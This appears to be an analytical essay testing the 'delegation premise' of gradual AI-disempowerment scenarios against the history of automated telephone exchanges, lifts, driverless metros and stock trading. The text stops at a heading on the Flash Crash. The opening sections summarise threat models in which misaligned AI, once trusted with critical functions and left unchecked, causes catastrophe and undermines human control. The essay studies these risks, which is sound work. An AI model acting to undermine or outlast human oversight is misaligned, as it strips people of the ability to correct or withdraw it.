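# How Past Automation of Critical Functions Bears on Forecasts of Delegation to AI

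## The question and how to measure a handover

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people used to do. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human factors design standard, adds that the device must accomplish the function independently. By that definition, a lift that stops level with the floor without an operator is automated, but a power drill is not. Over the past century or so, machines have taken over connecting telephone calls, driving lifts and some metro trains, much share trading, the split-second protection of power grids, emergency shutdown in chemical and nuclear plants, and much of the work of airline crews. People still decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Since 2024, companies have also been giving a growing share of software development to AI agents, which are programs that pursue a task through many steps with little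 supervision.

This history bears on a dispute about how AI could cause a catastrophe. Some arguments begin with a system that suddenly outstrips its makers, while others don't require any sudden change. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano describes, as one of two paths to disaster, a "slow-rolling catastrophe" in which machine learning makes societies better and better at getting whatever they can measure. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence through incremental progress, without a jump in capabilities or a coordinated attempt by machines to take power.

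Arguments of this kind depend on a claim about societies as much as on one about software. The claim about societies is that people will delegate enough critical functions to AI for its misalignment to be catastrophic. A critical function is a task whose failure or misuse can cause large, hard-to-reverse harm to many people. Delegating a function, or handing it over, means giving a machine the authority to act without a person approving each action. An AI system is misaligned if it tends to behave in ways that conflict with what its developers, its users or society intend.

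### The delegation premise

Spelled out, the delegation premise has four steps:

1. Organisations deploy capable AI in critical functions.
2. People stop checking each action.
3. Withdrawing the AI becomes costly, because other systems depend on it and people have lost the skill to replace it.
4. The AI turns out to be misaligned and does large harm, without any sudden jump in capability.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives a stark account of how deployment leads to dependence. Firms that decline to let AI guide their decisions fall behind rivals that do. The systems start with emails and administrative chores and end up running supply chains too large for any person to manage. By then, switching them off would be like shutting down a power grid, and the people who might have taken over no longer know how. Nobody has to intend to surrender authority, because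 each decision along the way saves time or money. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that a company insisting on strict human oversight would compete at a disadvantage, and that AI labour may run too fast and on too large a scale for close oversight to work anyway.

A handover could lead to harm if aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy, a possibility that *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) includes in its six-premise argument. Organisations could then deploy misaligned systems in good faith, relax their checks and grow dependent on them because the systems had seemed to work so far.

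Writers on AI risk distinguish active loss of control, in which an AI system's own behaviour undermines human control, from passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) defines the terms this way. In the delegation premise, passive loss of control comes first, and misalignment then does its damage in a society that has already stopped overseeing AI.

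The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for a severe loss of control: AI systems need the capabilities to undermine human control, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives them the opportunity. Past automation is evidence about deployment environments. It shows whether organisations put machines in charge of critical functions once the machines worked, whether people kept checking them, and whether anyone managed to take authority back. Those are the first three steps, and past automation provides almost no evidence about the fourth. Telephone switches and protective relays failed because parts broke, someone had entered the wrong setting, or a designer had overlooked a case. None of them had learned goals of its own, so even a perfect safety record would be little evidence of how likely an AI system is to be misaligned.

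We also have no reason to assume that the first three steps follow from one another. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that gradual scenarios contain feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a new technology opening a door that people can decide whether to walk through. On this view, people might refuse deployment, neglect or dependence, or reverse them after a fright, but whether they usually do is an empirical question.

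Forecasters disagree about whether AI will follow the pattern of past automation. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in their essay "AI as Normal Technology" for the Knight First Amendment Institute, expect that it will, spreading slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences. Kulveit and colleagues expect a break from the pattern because earlier machines took over narrow tasks, while AI may replace human thinking in every area.

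### Who sets the goal, and who could really stop the machine

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They add that control exists at different levels, and that losing it at a low level need not mean losing it at a higher one.

Cruise control illustrates the difference between execution and goal-setting authority. A driver sets it to 110 kilometres an hour, and the car adjusts the throttle uphill and downhill without her input. The car handles execution, which means carrying out actions within goals and limits that somebody has already set. The driver keeps goal-setting authority, which is the power to choose those goals and limits and to switch the system off. She chose the speed and the destination, can change either, and can turn off cruise control by touching the brake.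 Now suppose that her employer instead fits a speed limiter and sets the maximum from head office. She works the pedal herself again, so she does more of the execution than before, but her employer now holds part of the authority over speed.

Half an hour later the same driver, with cruise control on again, is reading a message on her phone when a lorry brakes ahead. The brake pedal works and she is free to press it, so she has nominal control, the formal right to decide or override. Effective control means having the time, information and skill to use that right. She lacks the information because she isn't watching the road, and she will soon lack the time. She may also lack the skill if she has never had to brake hard on a wet road. Liu and Xu (2025) make much the same distinction in *Human-controllable AI*, where they write that meaningful human control is more than a right to operate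 a system. People must also understand how it reaches its decisions, have means of intervention that work, and be answerable for the result.

Engineers and lawyers often classify human supervision by the person's position. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. This position does not determine whether control is effective. A clerk who approves several hundred recommendations a day without reading them is in the loop but controls very little. The clerk is also prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to miss what it fails to flag, despite evidence to the contrary. A plant operator who is on the loop may control a great deal if they have a clear alarm, ten minutes to respond and regular practice.

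### Stages and levels of automation

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides the most useful scheme for comparing very different machines. It divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. A machine can do a lot at one stage and nothing at the next. A sprinkler performs all four stages, while a smoke alarm senses particles and works out whether there are enough to matter, then leaves whoever hears it to choose what to do and act.

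For the degree of automation they used a ten-level scale, adapted from one that Sheridan and William Verplank had drawn up in 1978:

1. The computer offers no help, and the person decides and acts.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
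7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if the computer so decides.
10. It decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

Delegation, as used here, begins at level 6, where the machine goes ahead unless a person objects. At level 5, the human is in the loop. From level 6 up, a person is on the loop only while actually watching and able to intervene, which gets harder as the machine reports less. The wording of the levels best fits the stage of choosing what to do. For acquiring and analysing information, the labels "low" and "high" automation are usually enough.

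A household thermostat with a small display scores as follows.

| Stage | What the thermostat does | Degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Measures the room temperature | High |
| Analysing it | Compares the reading with the set temperature | High |
| Choosing | Selects heating on or heating off | Level 7: it acts, then shows a flame symbol |
| Acting | Switches the boiler | High |

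By these scores the thermostat is more thoroughly automated than most airliners, but people don't worry about it. This is partly because little can go wrong in a living room, and partly because the resident chose 20 degrees and can choose 17 tomorrow. The table leaves out the resident's choice because its four stages describe only execution. If the electricity supplier acquired the right to change the setting at peak hours, every entry would stay the same, even though goal-setting authority would have moved from the resident to the supplier. A description of any handover therefore needs a separate entry for who sets the goals.

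Stages also help clarify two common claims about automation. The first is that most trades are automated. This can mean that a computer matches buy orders with sell orders, that software splits a fund manager's large order into small ones and places them over an afternoon, or that a program picks which shares to buy. In the first two cases, a person may well have made the investment decision that the machine carries out, so someone who pictures the third case will overestimate what people have given up. The second claim is that pilots still fly the plane. Pilots do choose the altitude and heading and decide whether to divert, but the autopilot moves the control surfaces for most of a long flight. A listener who assumes that pilots do this too is likely to underestimate the handover.

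### Five measures

We compare the historical cases on five measures. Adoption lag and completeness bear on whether societies hand critical functions to machines at all. What people kept for themselves bears on whether they continue to check the machines. Reversals and responses to failures bear on whether societies can take the functions back.

Adoption lag is the number of years between the first working system and its use for most of the function. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor separate invention (a new method), innovation (a product built on it), adoption (one user's or firm's decision to use it) and diffusion (the spread of use through society). Measuring from the invention gives a longer lag than measuring from the first product that worked in service. This section uses the later starting point to isolate the delay that remains once the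 machine exists. For the end point, availability is a poor substitute for use. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40% of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but the same data gave an estimated share of working hours between 0.5% and 3.5%. Adoption therefore looks much further along when measured by people than by hours.

Completeness is the share of a function's decisions that machines make, plus a record of which decisions remain with people. That record can matter more than the share, because a machine might make 999 of every thousand decisions and leave a person the one that could kill somebody. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* offers a useful checklist for describing what a machine has received: the criticality of the systems it touches, its access to resources and channels through which it can affect the world, and its permissions to take particular actions.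 A machine with wide access but narrow permissions is in a very different position from one that also has wide permissions.

The record of what people kept covers the goals, the off switch, the handling of exceptions and legal responsibility. It should also show whether their control over each was effective. For example, if staff kept an override but have not practised using it for ten years, the record should include the lack of practice.

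Responses to failures are what organisations and governments did after the machine, or the people working with it, failed. They might withdraw the machine, restrict it, return the task to a person, retrain the staff or install more automation. Installing more automation counts against the simple expectation that accidents make societies more cautious about machines. The other responses are examples of the restraining feedback that Jedlička finds missing from gradual scenarios, though they differ widely in how much authority they return to people.

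Finally, a reversal occurs when an organisation takes back authority it had given to a machine or to a smaller crew. The definition deliberately excludes restrictions, such as a new speed limit on a driverless train, because the train still drives itself. Putting a driver back in the cab with authority over the controls would count. A case without reversals is hard to interpret on its own. Withdrawal may have become too difficult, as the delegation premise predicts, or the machine may have worked well enough that nobody wanted it gone. To tell these apart, we need to know whether anyone tried to take the authority back and, if so, what stopped them.

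## Telephone exchanges, lifts and driverless metros: complete but slow handovers

In 1920s New York, human operators connected telephone calls, drove lifts and ran subway trains. Machines now connect almost all calls and drive almost all lifts, and trains on some metro lines run with no staff aboard. Few jobs have been automated so completely, but the change took decades, and the reasons for the delay differ by function.

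### Telephone switching

At a manual exchange, a lamp on the switchboard showed that a caller was waiting. An "A" operator answered and asked for the number. She could connect some local calls herself, but usually passed the call to a "B" operator, who rang the other telephone and completed the circuit by plugging in a cord. The A operator also timed the call and wrote the billing ticket. At peak times, an A operator handled 200 to 300 calls an hour and a B operator 800 to 1,000, according to *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021), a history of how AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, replaced its operators.

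Almon Strowger, a Kansas City undertaker, invented the first mechanical switching system in 1889, allegedly because the local operator was a competitor's wife and was diverting his calls. In the version that eventually spread, each turn of a telephone's dial sent electrical pulses down the line. The pulses moved a series of selectors at the exchange until they completed a path to the number dialled. Callers still chose whom to ring, but the machine made the connection, so they no longer had to trust an operator to do it.

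AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it neither saved much money nor gave better service. The company waited until 1917 to advise its subsidiaries to install mechanical switches in large cities, where its engineers expected them to cut the need for operators by 70–80%. Its first dial telephones went into service in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. Dial reached 32% of the company's network by 1930 and 60% by 1940, but the last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, closed only in 1978.

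That makes almost ninety years from invention to completion, the figure people tend to remember. But the adoption lag, as defined earlier, ends when machines do most of the work, and AT&T passed that point in the 1930s. The lag was therefore over forty years from Strowger's invention, or under twenty-one from Norfolk. Individual towns changed even faster. Most were small enough to switch over all at once, so a subscriber might speak to an operator one evening and dial for herself the next morning.

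Feigenbaum and Gross give two explanations for the delay. One is that the operator's work was tied to nearly everything else AT&T did. Callers in big cities asked for exchanges by name, which they couldn't dial until the company put letters next to the digits. AT&T also needed new handsets and directories, another way to record calls for billing, mechanics to maintain the switches, and regulators' consent to new prices. It had to teach the public to dial, and some customers resented doing the operator's work.

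A small model shows why such ties can block a machine that works perfectly well. Suppose that a firm carries out several activities, each of which combines a task of its own with one shared task, in this case switching. The unit cost of an activity is

1 − ½α(s + t) − β·m

where s is 1 if the firm has automated switching and 0 if not, t is the same for the activity's own task, and m is 1 if the two match (both manual or both automated). Automating a task saves ½α, and matching saves β. With everything manual the cost is 1 − β. With only switching automated it is 1 − ½α, so automating the switchboard alone raises costs whenever β is greater than ½α. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.15, for example, the cost goes from 0.85 up to 0.90. Automating everything would bring it down to 0.65, but then the firm has to pay for all the conversions.

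The other explanation is city size. A network of Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, or more than a billion for 45,000 subscribers. If the cost of manual service grows with the number of possible connections, so does the saving from mechanical switching, and a town with a tenth of a city's subscribers saves only about a hundredth as much. Adoption rates are consistent with this explanation. By 1940, 98% of the fifty largest cities in the sample had at least some mechanical switching, compared with 79% of cities ranked 51 to 100, 31% of those ranked 101 to 500, and 7% of the rest.

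Feigenbaum and Gross dated the changeovers using more than 26,000 newspaper pages and AT&T's own list for larger cities. They found 688 cities that had made the change, in whole or in part, by April 1940, and linked the dates to census records of who worked in the telephone industry. Among 2,846 cities of up to 100,000 people, they compared the change in employment after a changeover with the change in cities that had not yet had one, controlling for state trends and city size. The number of operators fell by nearly half, while the numbers of clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers rose. The remaining operators were older on average, and people still handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies.

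The evidence that city size mattered is strong, but the evidence for the organisational explanation is weaker. The census shows that exchanges reorganised when they automated, but not that the need to reorganise had held them back. Feigenbaum and Gross rely on company records for that claim, and those records also show that the switches were no better than the operators until the late 1910s, which is a simpler explanation for the early delay.

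AT&T's monopoly might also have made it slow to automate. Feigenbaum and Gross reply that its regulators rewarded capital spending, and that automation took from 1912 to 1976 in Britain and from 1912 to 1991 in Australia. But state monopolies ran the telephones in both countries, so the comparison doesn't show how fast competing firms would have moved. They may have been faster, since some small independent American companies adopted Strowger's system well before AT&T did, especially in rural places where they struggled to staff a switchboard around the clock.

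Returning to manual switching soon became impractical. In 1930, one observer warned that at its current rate of growth AT&T would soon need most of the young women in American cities as operators. The existing workforce also dispersed. Feigenbaum and Gross's *Answering the Call of Automation* found that a decade after a changeover, former operators were more likely than similar women to be in lower-paying work or out of work, although later cohorts of young women found other jobs. When a software fault disrupted AT&T's long-distance network for nine hours in January 1990, engineers stabilised the switches and corrected the program. Nobody could have staffed a manual replacement. The delegation premise predicts this kind of dependence, though here it arose because the network had outgrown what people could do by hand.

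### Lifts

Inventors had worked out most of the parts of a self-service lift by 1895. *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, a series in Elevator World by the architectural historian Lee Gray, traces the patents. In John Clark's 1886 design, the rider held down a button until the car reached the right floor. In Andrew Coyle's 1891 design, the rider pressed a button once, and the car travelled to the floor and stopped by itself. A switch under the car's floor, triggered by the passenger's weight, disabled the landing buttons so that nobody outside could call away an occupied car. Cyprien Mailloux added a safety interlock that prevented the lift from moving unless all the landing doors were closed.

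By the early 1900s, private houses and small apartment buildings had driverless lifts, but large buildings kept their operators for another half-century. The usual explanation is that people were afraid to ride without an operator. *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism* (Henn 2015), a report for American public radio, describes people in about 1900 walking into the new lifts, finding no operator and walking straight out.

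Fear was part of the reason, but early automatic lifts also couldn't do what a large building needed. They answered one call at a time and stopped level with the floor only if they travelled slowly. Otis, the leading manufacturer, dealt with both problems in the 1920s. Automatic levelling let fast cars stop accurately, and "collective control" let a car pick up everyone going the same way. In 1925 its engineers applied for patents on one version with an operator and one without. The operator's version had switches for running at half speed, passing floors when the car was full, and moving with the doors open in a fire. Elevator World reads these features as a sign of reluctance to take the operator out of large buildings.

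Owners had good reason to want self-service lifts. Two lifts running day and night needed four operators, whose wages came to about $4,000 a year, according to a 1927 paper by an Otis engineer that Gray cites. Some buildings compromised with "dual control", under which an operator drove at rush hour and passengers pressed the buttons the rest of the time. Riders of fully self-service lifts still opened and closed the doors by hand, even though powered doors already existed. Gray suspects that the powered doors of the day were too crude to be safe unattended.

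The tallest buildings still needed a starter, who stood in the lobby and told each operator when to leave so that the cars didn't bunch together or all wait at the same floor. Gray says in an interview with Goldstein (2024), *What Elevators Teach Us About Technology, Design, and Human Behavior*, that operators stayed until the 1950s because buildings depended on people to manage this traffic. In the early 1950s, manufacturers began to sell equipment that dispatched a group of lifts automatically. Small apartment buildings had already used lifts without operators for decades. The lift engineer Stephen Nichols, quoted in The Health Care Blog, dates the first one to 1950, in the Atlantic Refining Building in Dallas, which can't be right for lifts in general but fits the arrival of self-service in large office buildings.

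The popular account credits the switch to automatic lifts to a strike by New York's lift operators in September 1945, which kept one and a half million office workers from their jobs. According to Henn, building owners then demanded a change, and the industry tried to persuade the public to accept automatic lifts with advertisements, soothing recorded voices and a big red stop button.

Lift operators were more numerous five years after the 1945 strike than five years before it, and their numbers then declined over decades. The U.S. Census Bureau counted about 68,000 in 1930, 87,000 in 1940, 95,000 in 1950, 77,000 in 1960 and 37,000 in 1970. There had also been earlier strikes. One in 1943 left thousands of office workers climbing the stairs at Radio City, as Dominion's *Skyscraper Liftmen on Strike* (1943) reported, and United Press Association's *Left in the Lift* describes an earlier stoppage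 that was a smaller repeat of one the year before. In 1945, both sides agreed to arbitration within the week, according to the Timaru Herald's *Lift Workers' Strike* (1945).

The story about frightened passengers is also doubtful. In the interview with Goldstein, Gray tells it about Lever House, a New York skyscraper of the early 1950s, and adds that people quickly got over their surprise. If the story is about that building, it is weak evidence about the previous fifty years. The idea of a stop button also predates the Second World War, since Otis's 1925 design for passengers had a safety switch in the car.

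The strike may still have mattered. An owner who had lost a week's business had a new reason to order automatic lifts, and such orders would take years to show up in a census. But the timing fits automatic dispatch better than the strike. Some owners kept operators even after installing automatic lifts. Elevator World's *Talking Elevators* quotes a 1954 *New Yorker* article reporting that operators would run many of the new lifts until the owners thought their tenants brave enough to press the buttons. Westinghouse and Otis sold recorded announcements to help passengers adjust.

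After that, the number of lift operators fell quickly. New York had 35,000 in 1950 and 10,000 in 1963, according to a union president's count in Realtime1960s' reposted news item *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction*. The Empire State Building was about to spend $2 million on 58 automatic lifts, and dismissing 65 operators was expected to recover the money within five years. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 census, lift operator was the only one whose disappearance by 2010 the economist James Bessen could attribute largely to automation, according to Charter's *What history says about the risk of AI automating jobs away*.

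The adoption lag for automatic lifts was over half a century if the push-button lift of the 1890s counts as the first working system. But that lift could not have served an office tower, and most operators had gone within twenty years of the introduction of automatic dispatch systems that could.

### Metro trains

Railway engineers classify metro lines by grade of automation (GoA), which describes how the tasks of running a train are split between the equipment and the staff aboard.

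| Grade | What the equipment does | What staff on the train do |
|---|---|---|
| GoA 1 | Brakes if the driver goes too fast or passes a stop signal | Drive, work the doors and deal with emergencies |
| GoA 2 | Drives and stops the train between stations | Start the train, usually work the doors, watch the track and take over if needed |
| GoA 3 | Drives with nobody in the cab | Help passengers, deal with emergencies and sometimes work the doors |
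| GoA 4 | Runs the train, including the doors, unattended | Nothing: staff supervise from a control room |

London's Victoria line, which opened in 1968, was the first full-scale metro line to run at what engineers now call GoA 2. The operator in the cab closes the doors and presses a pair of buttons, and the train by itself accelerates, keeps to the speed limits and stops at the next station. The operator is in the loop for each departure and on the loop between stations.

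Unattended urban lines followed in Kobe (Japan) in 1981, Lille (France) in 1983 and Vancouver in 1985. Trains on a GoA 4 line drive themselves, but human controllers still decide where and when they run, watch them on screens and talk to passengers, and they can halt the service.

Over three decades later, unattended trains were still the exception. The International Association of Public Transport counted just over 1,000 kilometres of fully automated metro in 2018, or about 7% of the world's network. The length has grown since then, and Riyadh's driverless metro alone added about 176 kilometres when it opened in 2024–25. But even if the driverless length had tripled after 2018 and nobody had built any other kind of line, it would still make up less than a fifth of the total. By the measure used here, the adoption lag for unattended metros is over forty years and still growing.

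Builders of a new line can plan for unattended trains from the start. They can make the platforms straight, fit screen doors along the edge, put walkways in the tunnels so passengers can get out, and order trains and signals that work together. On an old line, engineers have to make these changes to a railway that is still in use, often on curved platforms and in the few hours when no trains run. The operator also has to negotiate with drivers whose jobs it is about to eliminate.

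Existing metro lines can be converted to driverless operation. Nuremberg converted its U2 line by 2010, and Paris converted Line 1, which dates from 1900, by the end of 2012, running driverless trains among staffed ones during the changeover. But the benefit is smaller than it was for lifts, partly because removing a train driver saves much less per passenger. A lift operator served perhaps a dozen passengers at a time, while a train driver carries several hundred. At GoA 2, the equipment already does most of the driving, so much of the gain in speed and regularity has been made before the driver is removed.

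The Victoria line shows how stable such a halfway point can be. London kept an operator in every cab when it replaced the line's original trains between 2009 and 2011 and installed new signalling, even though that would have been the natural time to remove the operators.

### Closed systems that can stop

In all three functions, people simplified the machine's surroundings until it had few situations to deal with. A lift moves along rails in a shaft, and its doors keep people out of the way. A metro train has its own track, and platform doors or sensors deal with most of what might fall onto it. A telephone switch receives only pulses for the digits 0 to 9. For this to work, AT&T had to teach millions of customers to turn a vague spoken request into a number. The machines could therefore take over without anything like an operator's general competence.

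These systems also had a safe state, which is a condition that a machine can reach quickly from almost any situation and in which it does no serious harm while people work out what to do. For a lift or a train, the safe state is standing still. For a telephone switch, it is usually a failed call, which the caller can try again, although a failed call to the fire brigade can be dangerous.

A well-engineered system is designed so that a fault triggers the safe state. Elisha Otis demonstrated this in New York in 1853 by having a man cut the rope that held up the platform he was standing on. The platform's weight on the rope had kept a spring compressed. When the rope was cut, the spring pushed two iron bars into toothed rails at the sides, and the platform stopped after a short drop. Train brakes likewise come on when the train loses the signal or pressure that holds them off. Nobody aboard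 needs to notice the fault, so removing the driver or lift operator does not remove the main protection.

Having a safe state seems close to necessary for a full handover of a dangerous task. Chemical and nuclear plants have something like it in automatic shutdown, although a reactor still needs cooling afterwards. An airliner cannot stop in mid-air, and airlines still put two pilots in the cockpit. But a safe state does not guarantee a full handover. The Victoria line has had one since 1968 and still has operators.

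A stopped train or lift is also not always safe for long. Passengers in a stalled train may need to escape from smoke. A lift that cannot move with its doors open could trap someone in a fire, so Otis's engineers put an override for the operator behind glass. Where trains run without staff on board, controllers and station staff have to handle such emergencies.

The principle can also fail in its implementation. In June 2019, an unattended train on Yokohama's Kanazawa Seaside Line set off from its terminus in the wrong direction and hit the buffers, injuring more than a dozen people. A broken wire had kept the command to change direction from reaching the motors, and their controls had kept the previous direction instead of keeping the train stopped. The company put drivers back on the trains when service resumed a few days later. This reversal was possible because the trains still had manual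 controls and the company still had people who could use them. It lasted about three months, until engineers had modified the equipment and the trains went back to running unattended.

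## Stock trading: from floor specialists to algorithms

Like a lift, a stock exchange can stop, but it is a far less closed system. Anyone with a broker can send it an order, traders profit by outguessing one another, and prices react to news from anywhere. Machines nevertheless took over most of the work of trading American shares, piece by piece, between the mid-1970s and the late 2000s. People still choose the investments for much of the money.

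### The specialist's job, piece by piece

For most of the twentieth century, each stock on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had a specialist, a trader who ran the market in it from a post on the floor. He announced the highest price anyone would pay and the lowest at which anyone would sell, and he matched buyers with sellers. When their orders didn't balance, the exchange expected him to trade with his own money. If investors wanted to sell 10,000 shares and buy only 6,000, he might buy the other 4,000 and sell them later.

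Automation of stock trading began with the delivery of orders. In 1976 the NYSE introduced DOT, a system that sent orders for 100 shares straight to the specialist's post, so that nobody had to walk them across the floor. The exchange later opened it to larger orders and in 1984 renamed it SuperDOT. *The Shrinking New York Stock Exchange Floor and the Hybrid Market* (Hendershott and Moulton, 2007) reports that specialists and floor brokers accounted for 70% of the exchange's volume in 1990–91, about half in 1999 and less than 10% by the middle of 2007.

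Even when most orders arrived electronically, people still handled them. Until 2003, specialists and their clerks typed in changes to the quotes and could barely keep up. Software then began to update the quotes whenever a new order changed the best price.

Matching orders took longer to automate. The Toronto exchange began matching orders by computer in 1977, but the NYSE did not allow automatic execution until 2000, and then only for orders of up to 1,099 shares and only if the sender asked for it. Between October 2006 and January 2007, the NYSE rolled out its Hybrid Market, which raised the limit to a million shares and made automatic execution the default.

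Meanwhile, investors were automating the choice of when to trade. A pension fund that wanted 30,000 IBM shares used to hire a floor broker, who bought a few at a time to avoid pushing up the price. By the mid-2000s, order-splitting software could do the same job more cheaply, choosing the timing, price and size of each piece. Other programs also chose which shares to buy, and traded with their owners' money without anyone approving each trade.

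Regulators did much to bring this about. In 1975 Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, to link the country's exchanges into a national system. A 1998 SEC rule, Regulation ATS, made it easier for electronic trading venues to compete with exchanges. In 2000 the SEC ordered exchanges to quote prices in cents instead of sixteenths of a dollar, which cut the margin a human dealer could earn on each share.

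The last big push toward automation came from Regulation NMS, which the SEC adopted in 2005. It stopped trading venues from executing an order at a worse price than another venue was displaying. But it protected only quotes that a computer could trade against immediately, so venues could ignore a better price if a specialist had to approve the trade by hand. The NYSE gave this as one of its reasons for launching Hybrid. The exchange's share of trading in its listed companies still fell from 79% in January 2005 to 25% in October 2009. In 2008 it replaced specialists with "designated market makers", who must keep quoting prices but no longer see incoming orders before everyone else.

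The adoption lag depends on which part of the job we measure. Electronic orders took about 23 years from the introduction of DOT to reach half of the NYSE's volume. Automatic matching took about thirty years counting from its introduction in Toronto, but only seven from its restricted debut in New York. By then competition had made manual trading expensive, as the delegation premise predicts, although a regulation had helped shape that competition.

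### How much trading the machines do

High-frequency trading (HFT) is the fastest kind of automated trading. Firms trade with their own money, place and cancel orders within fractions of a second, and try to end the day holding few or no shares. The research firm TABB Group estimated that HFT made up 21% of US share volume in 2005 and 61% in 2009, although another TABB estimate, published in 2009, was 73%. The Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* cites estimates from the broker Rosenblatt Securities of up to two-thirds for 2008 to 2011 and about half afterwards. Most estimates for recent years are still around half.

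These numbers are less certain than they look because HFT has no legal definition. Some analysts identify it by behaviour, such as a high rate of cancelled orders, but an ordinary fund's order-splitting software can behave the same way. Others list HFT firms and then have to decide whether to count a fast trading desk inside a large bank. A 2007 forecast put all algorithmic trading at about half of US volume by 2010. By 2009, most estimates already put HFT, which is only one part of algorithmic trading, above that share.

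HFT firms' share of trading also depends on how you count it, because every trade has a buyer and a seller. If HFT firms are on exactly one side of 80 of every 100 trades, they take part in 80% of trades but do only 40% of the buying and selling.

Bond trading was slower to automate than stock trading. A company usually has one main class of share but may have dozens of bonds, each with its own maturity date and interest rate, and many of them don't trade on a given day. So investors telephoned dealers for prices. Since about 2000, electronic platforms have let investors hold auctions in which several dealers quote prices at once. Hendershott and Madhavan (2012) found in *Click or Call?* that these auctions can work even for bonds that seldom trade. But in the mid-2020s, people still arranged roughly half of the trading in higher-rated US corporate bonds by telephone or chat message.

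By the early 2000s, dealers traded the newest US government bonds with each other mostly electronically. These bonds are uniform and change hands constantly. The technology was also available for older bonds, so electronic trading was probably less common in those because they are less standardised. Telephone companies had faced a similar need for standardisation when they required callers to reduce a spoken request to a string of digits.

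### Whether markets worked better with fewer people

The NYSE switched to automatic quotes in stages, which gave economists an unusually clean test of their effect. The exchange started with six heavily traded shares on 29 January 2003, added more than 200 over the next two months, and moved the rest on 27 May. For four months, some shares had automatic quotes and others didn't, while general market news affected both. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2008) used the staggered dates to compare 1,082 shares from December 2002 to July 2003.

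They wanted to know whether algorithms made trading cheaper. A standard measure of cost is the effective half-spread, the gap between the price an investor gets and the midpoint of the best buying and selling quotes. It has two parts:

effective half-spread = realised half-spread + price impact

Suppose the quotes are $19.98 and $20.02, so the midpoint is $20.00. An investor who buys at $20.02 pays a half-spread of 2 cents. If the midpoint has risen to $20.015 five minutes later, the seller has lost 1.5 cents by selling before the rise, and this loss is the price impact. The remaining half a cent is the realised half-spread, roughly what the seller earned for being willing to trade.

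After automatic quoting began, the effective half-spread for the largest fifth of companies fell by 0.17 basis points (hundredths of a percent). An investor trading 1,000 shares at the group's average price of $45.90 saved only about 78 cents, but these companies' shares traded in very large volumes.

Hendershott and colleagues couldn't see which orders came from algorithms, so they used the number of electronic messages as a proxy. Messages rose by about half in the most active shares after quoting became automatic. They used the dates when automatic quoting began to separate the effect of algorithms from other things that might make trading cheaper. For the largest companies, each $100 fall in the value of trading per message, a sign of more algorithmic trading, reduced the effective half-spread by 0.18 basis points. Price impact fell by 0.53 basis points, and the realised half-spread rose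 by 0.35.

The researchers had expected competition from machines to squeeze dealers' earnings, so the rise in the realised half-spread surprised them. They attribute it to programs that could detect a jump in the wider market and withdraw an outdated quote before anyone traded against it. This reduced losses for the firms using them, and because few firms yet had good programs, those that did could keep part of the gain.

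The experiment has clear limits. It showed no reliable effect on costs among smaller companies, but most of them switched on the same final day, so there was little to compare. The exchange had also chosen some of the early shares because their specialists liked new technology. Above all, specialists were still matching most trades by hand, so the results concern one part of their job during a few calm months. Hendershott and colleagues warned that in a falling market the owners of algorithms might turn them off, as some dealers had stopped answering their telephones in the 1987 crash.

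Hendershott and Moulton found less favourable results for automatic matching. They compared 500 NYSE shares with 500 similar ones on Nasdaq, a rival exchange that was already electronic, over the period when Hybrid was introduced. The floor's share of volume dropped from 15% in the month before each share's switch to 11% in the month after. Orders went through faster, but trading costs and short-lived price swings increased. Hendershott and Moulton suggest that brokers who met every day had reason to cooperate, and that anonymous trading removed that reason.

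The NYSE closed its floor on 23 March 2020 because of the pandemic and began to reopen it on 26 May, while electronic trading continued throughout. In *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025) again used shares on other markets as a comparison and found that the closure widened spreads and increased pricing errors. University at Buffalo School of Management's *Not so fast, robots* (2023) reports that pricing errors rose by 2–6%.

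Hu and Murphy (2020), however, found in *Vestigial Tails?* that the closing auction, which sets the day's final price, became easier to predict when the floor shut. Floor brokers could enter and change orders after the deadline for everyone else, so the information the exchange published before the auction was a poor guide to the result. Five minutes before the close, the matched volume it reported was usually 56% of the final figure. This rose to 84% while the floor was shut and fell again when the brokers returned. Roesch, by contrast, lists auction quality among the things that got worse.

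The disagreement may result from how each team measured an auction, but the finding about trading during the day is compatible with the one about information before the close. Brokers can help their clients, and even the market as a whole, while one of their privileges puts other investors at a disadvantage. The exchange also has a commercial reason to keep the brokers. Hu and Murphy estimate that brokers' late orders earned it between $52 million and $101 million in extra fees in 2018.

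Either way, the effects were modest. One of the world's largest exchanges ran for two months during a financial panic with no one on its floor. The people who normally worked there still added something, but by 2020 the market no longer depended on them.

### The Flash Crash

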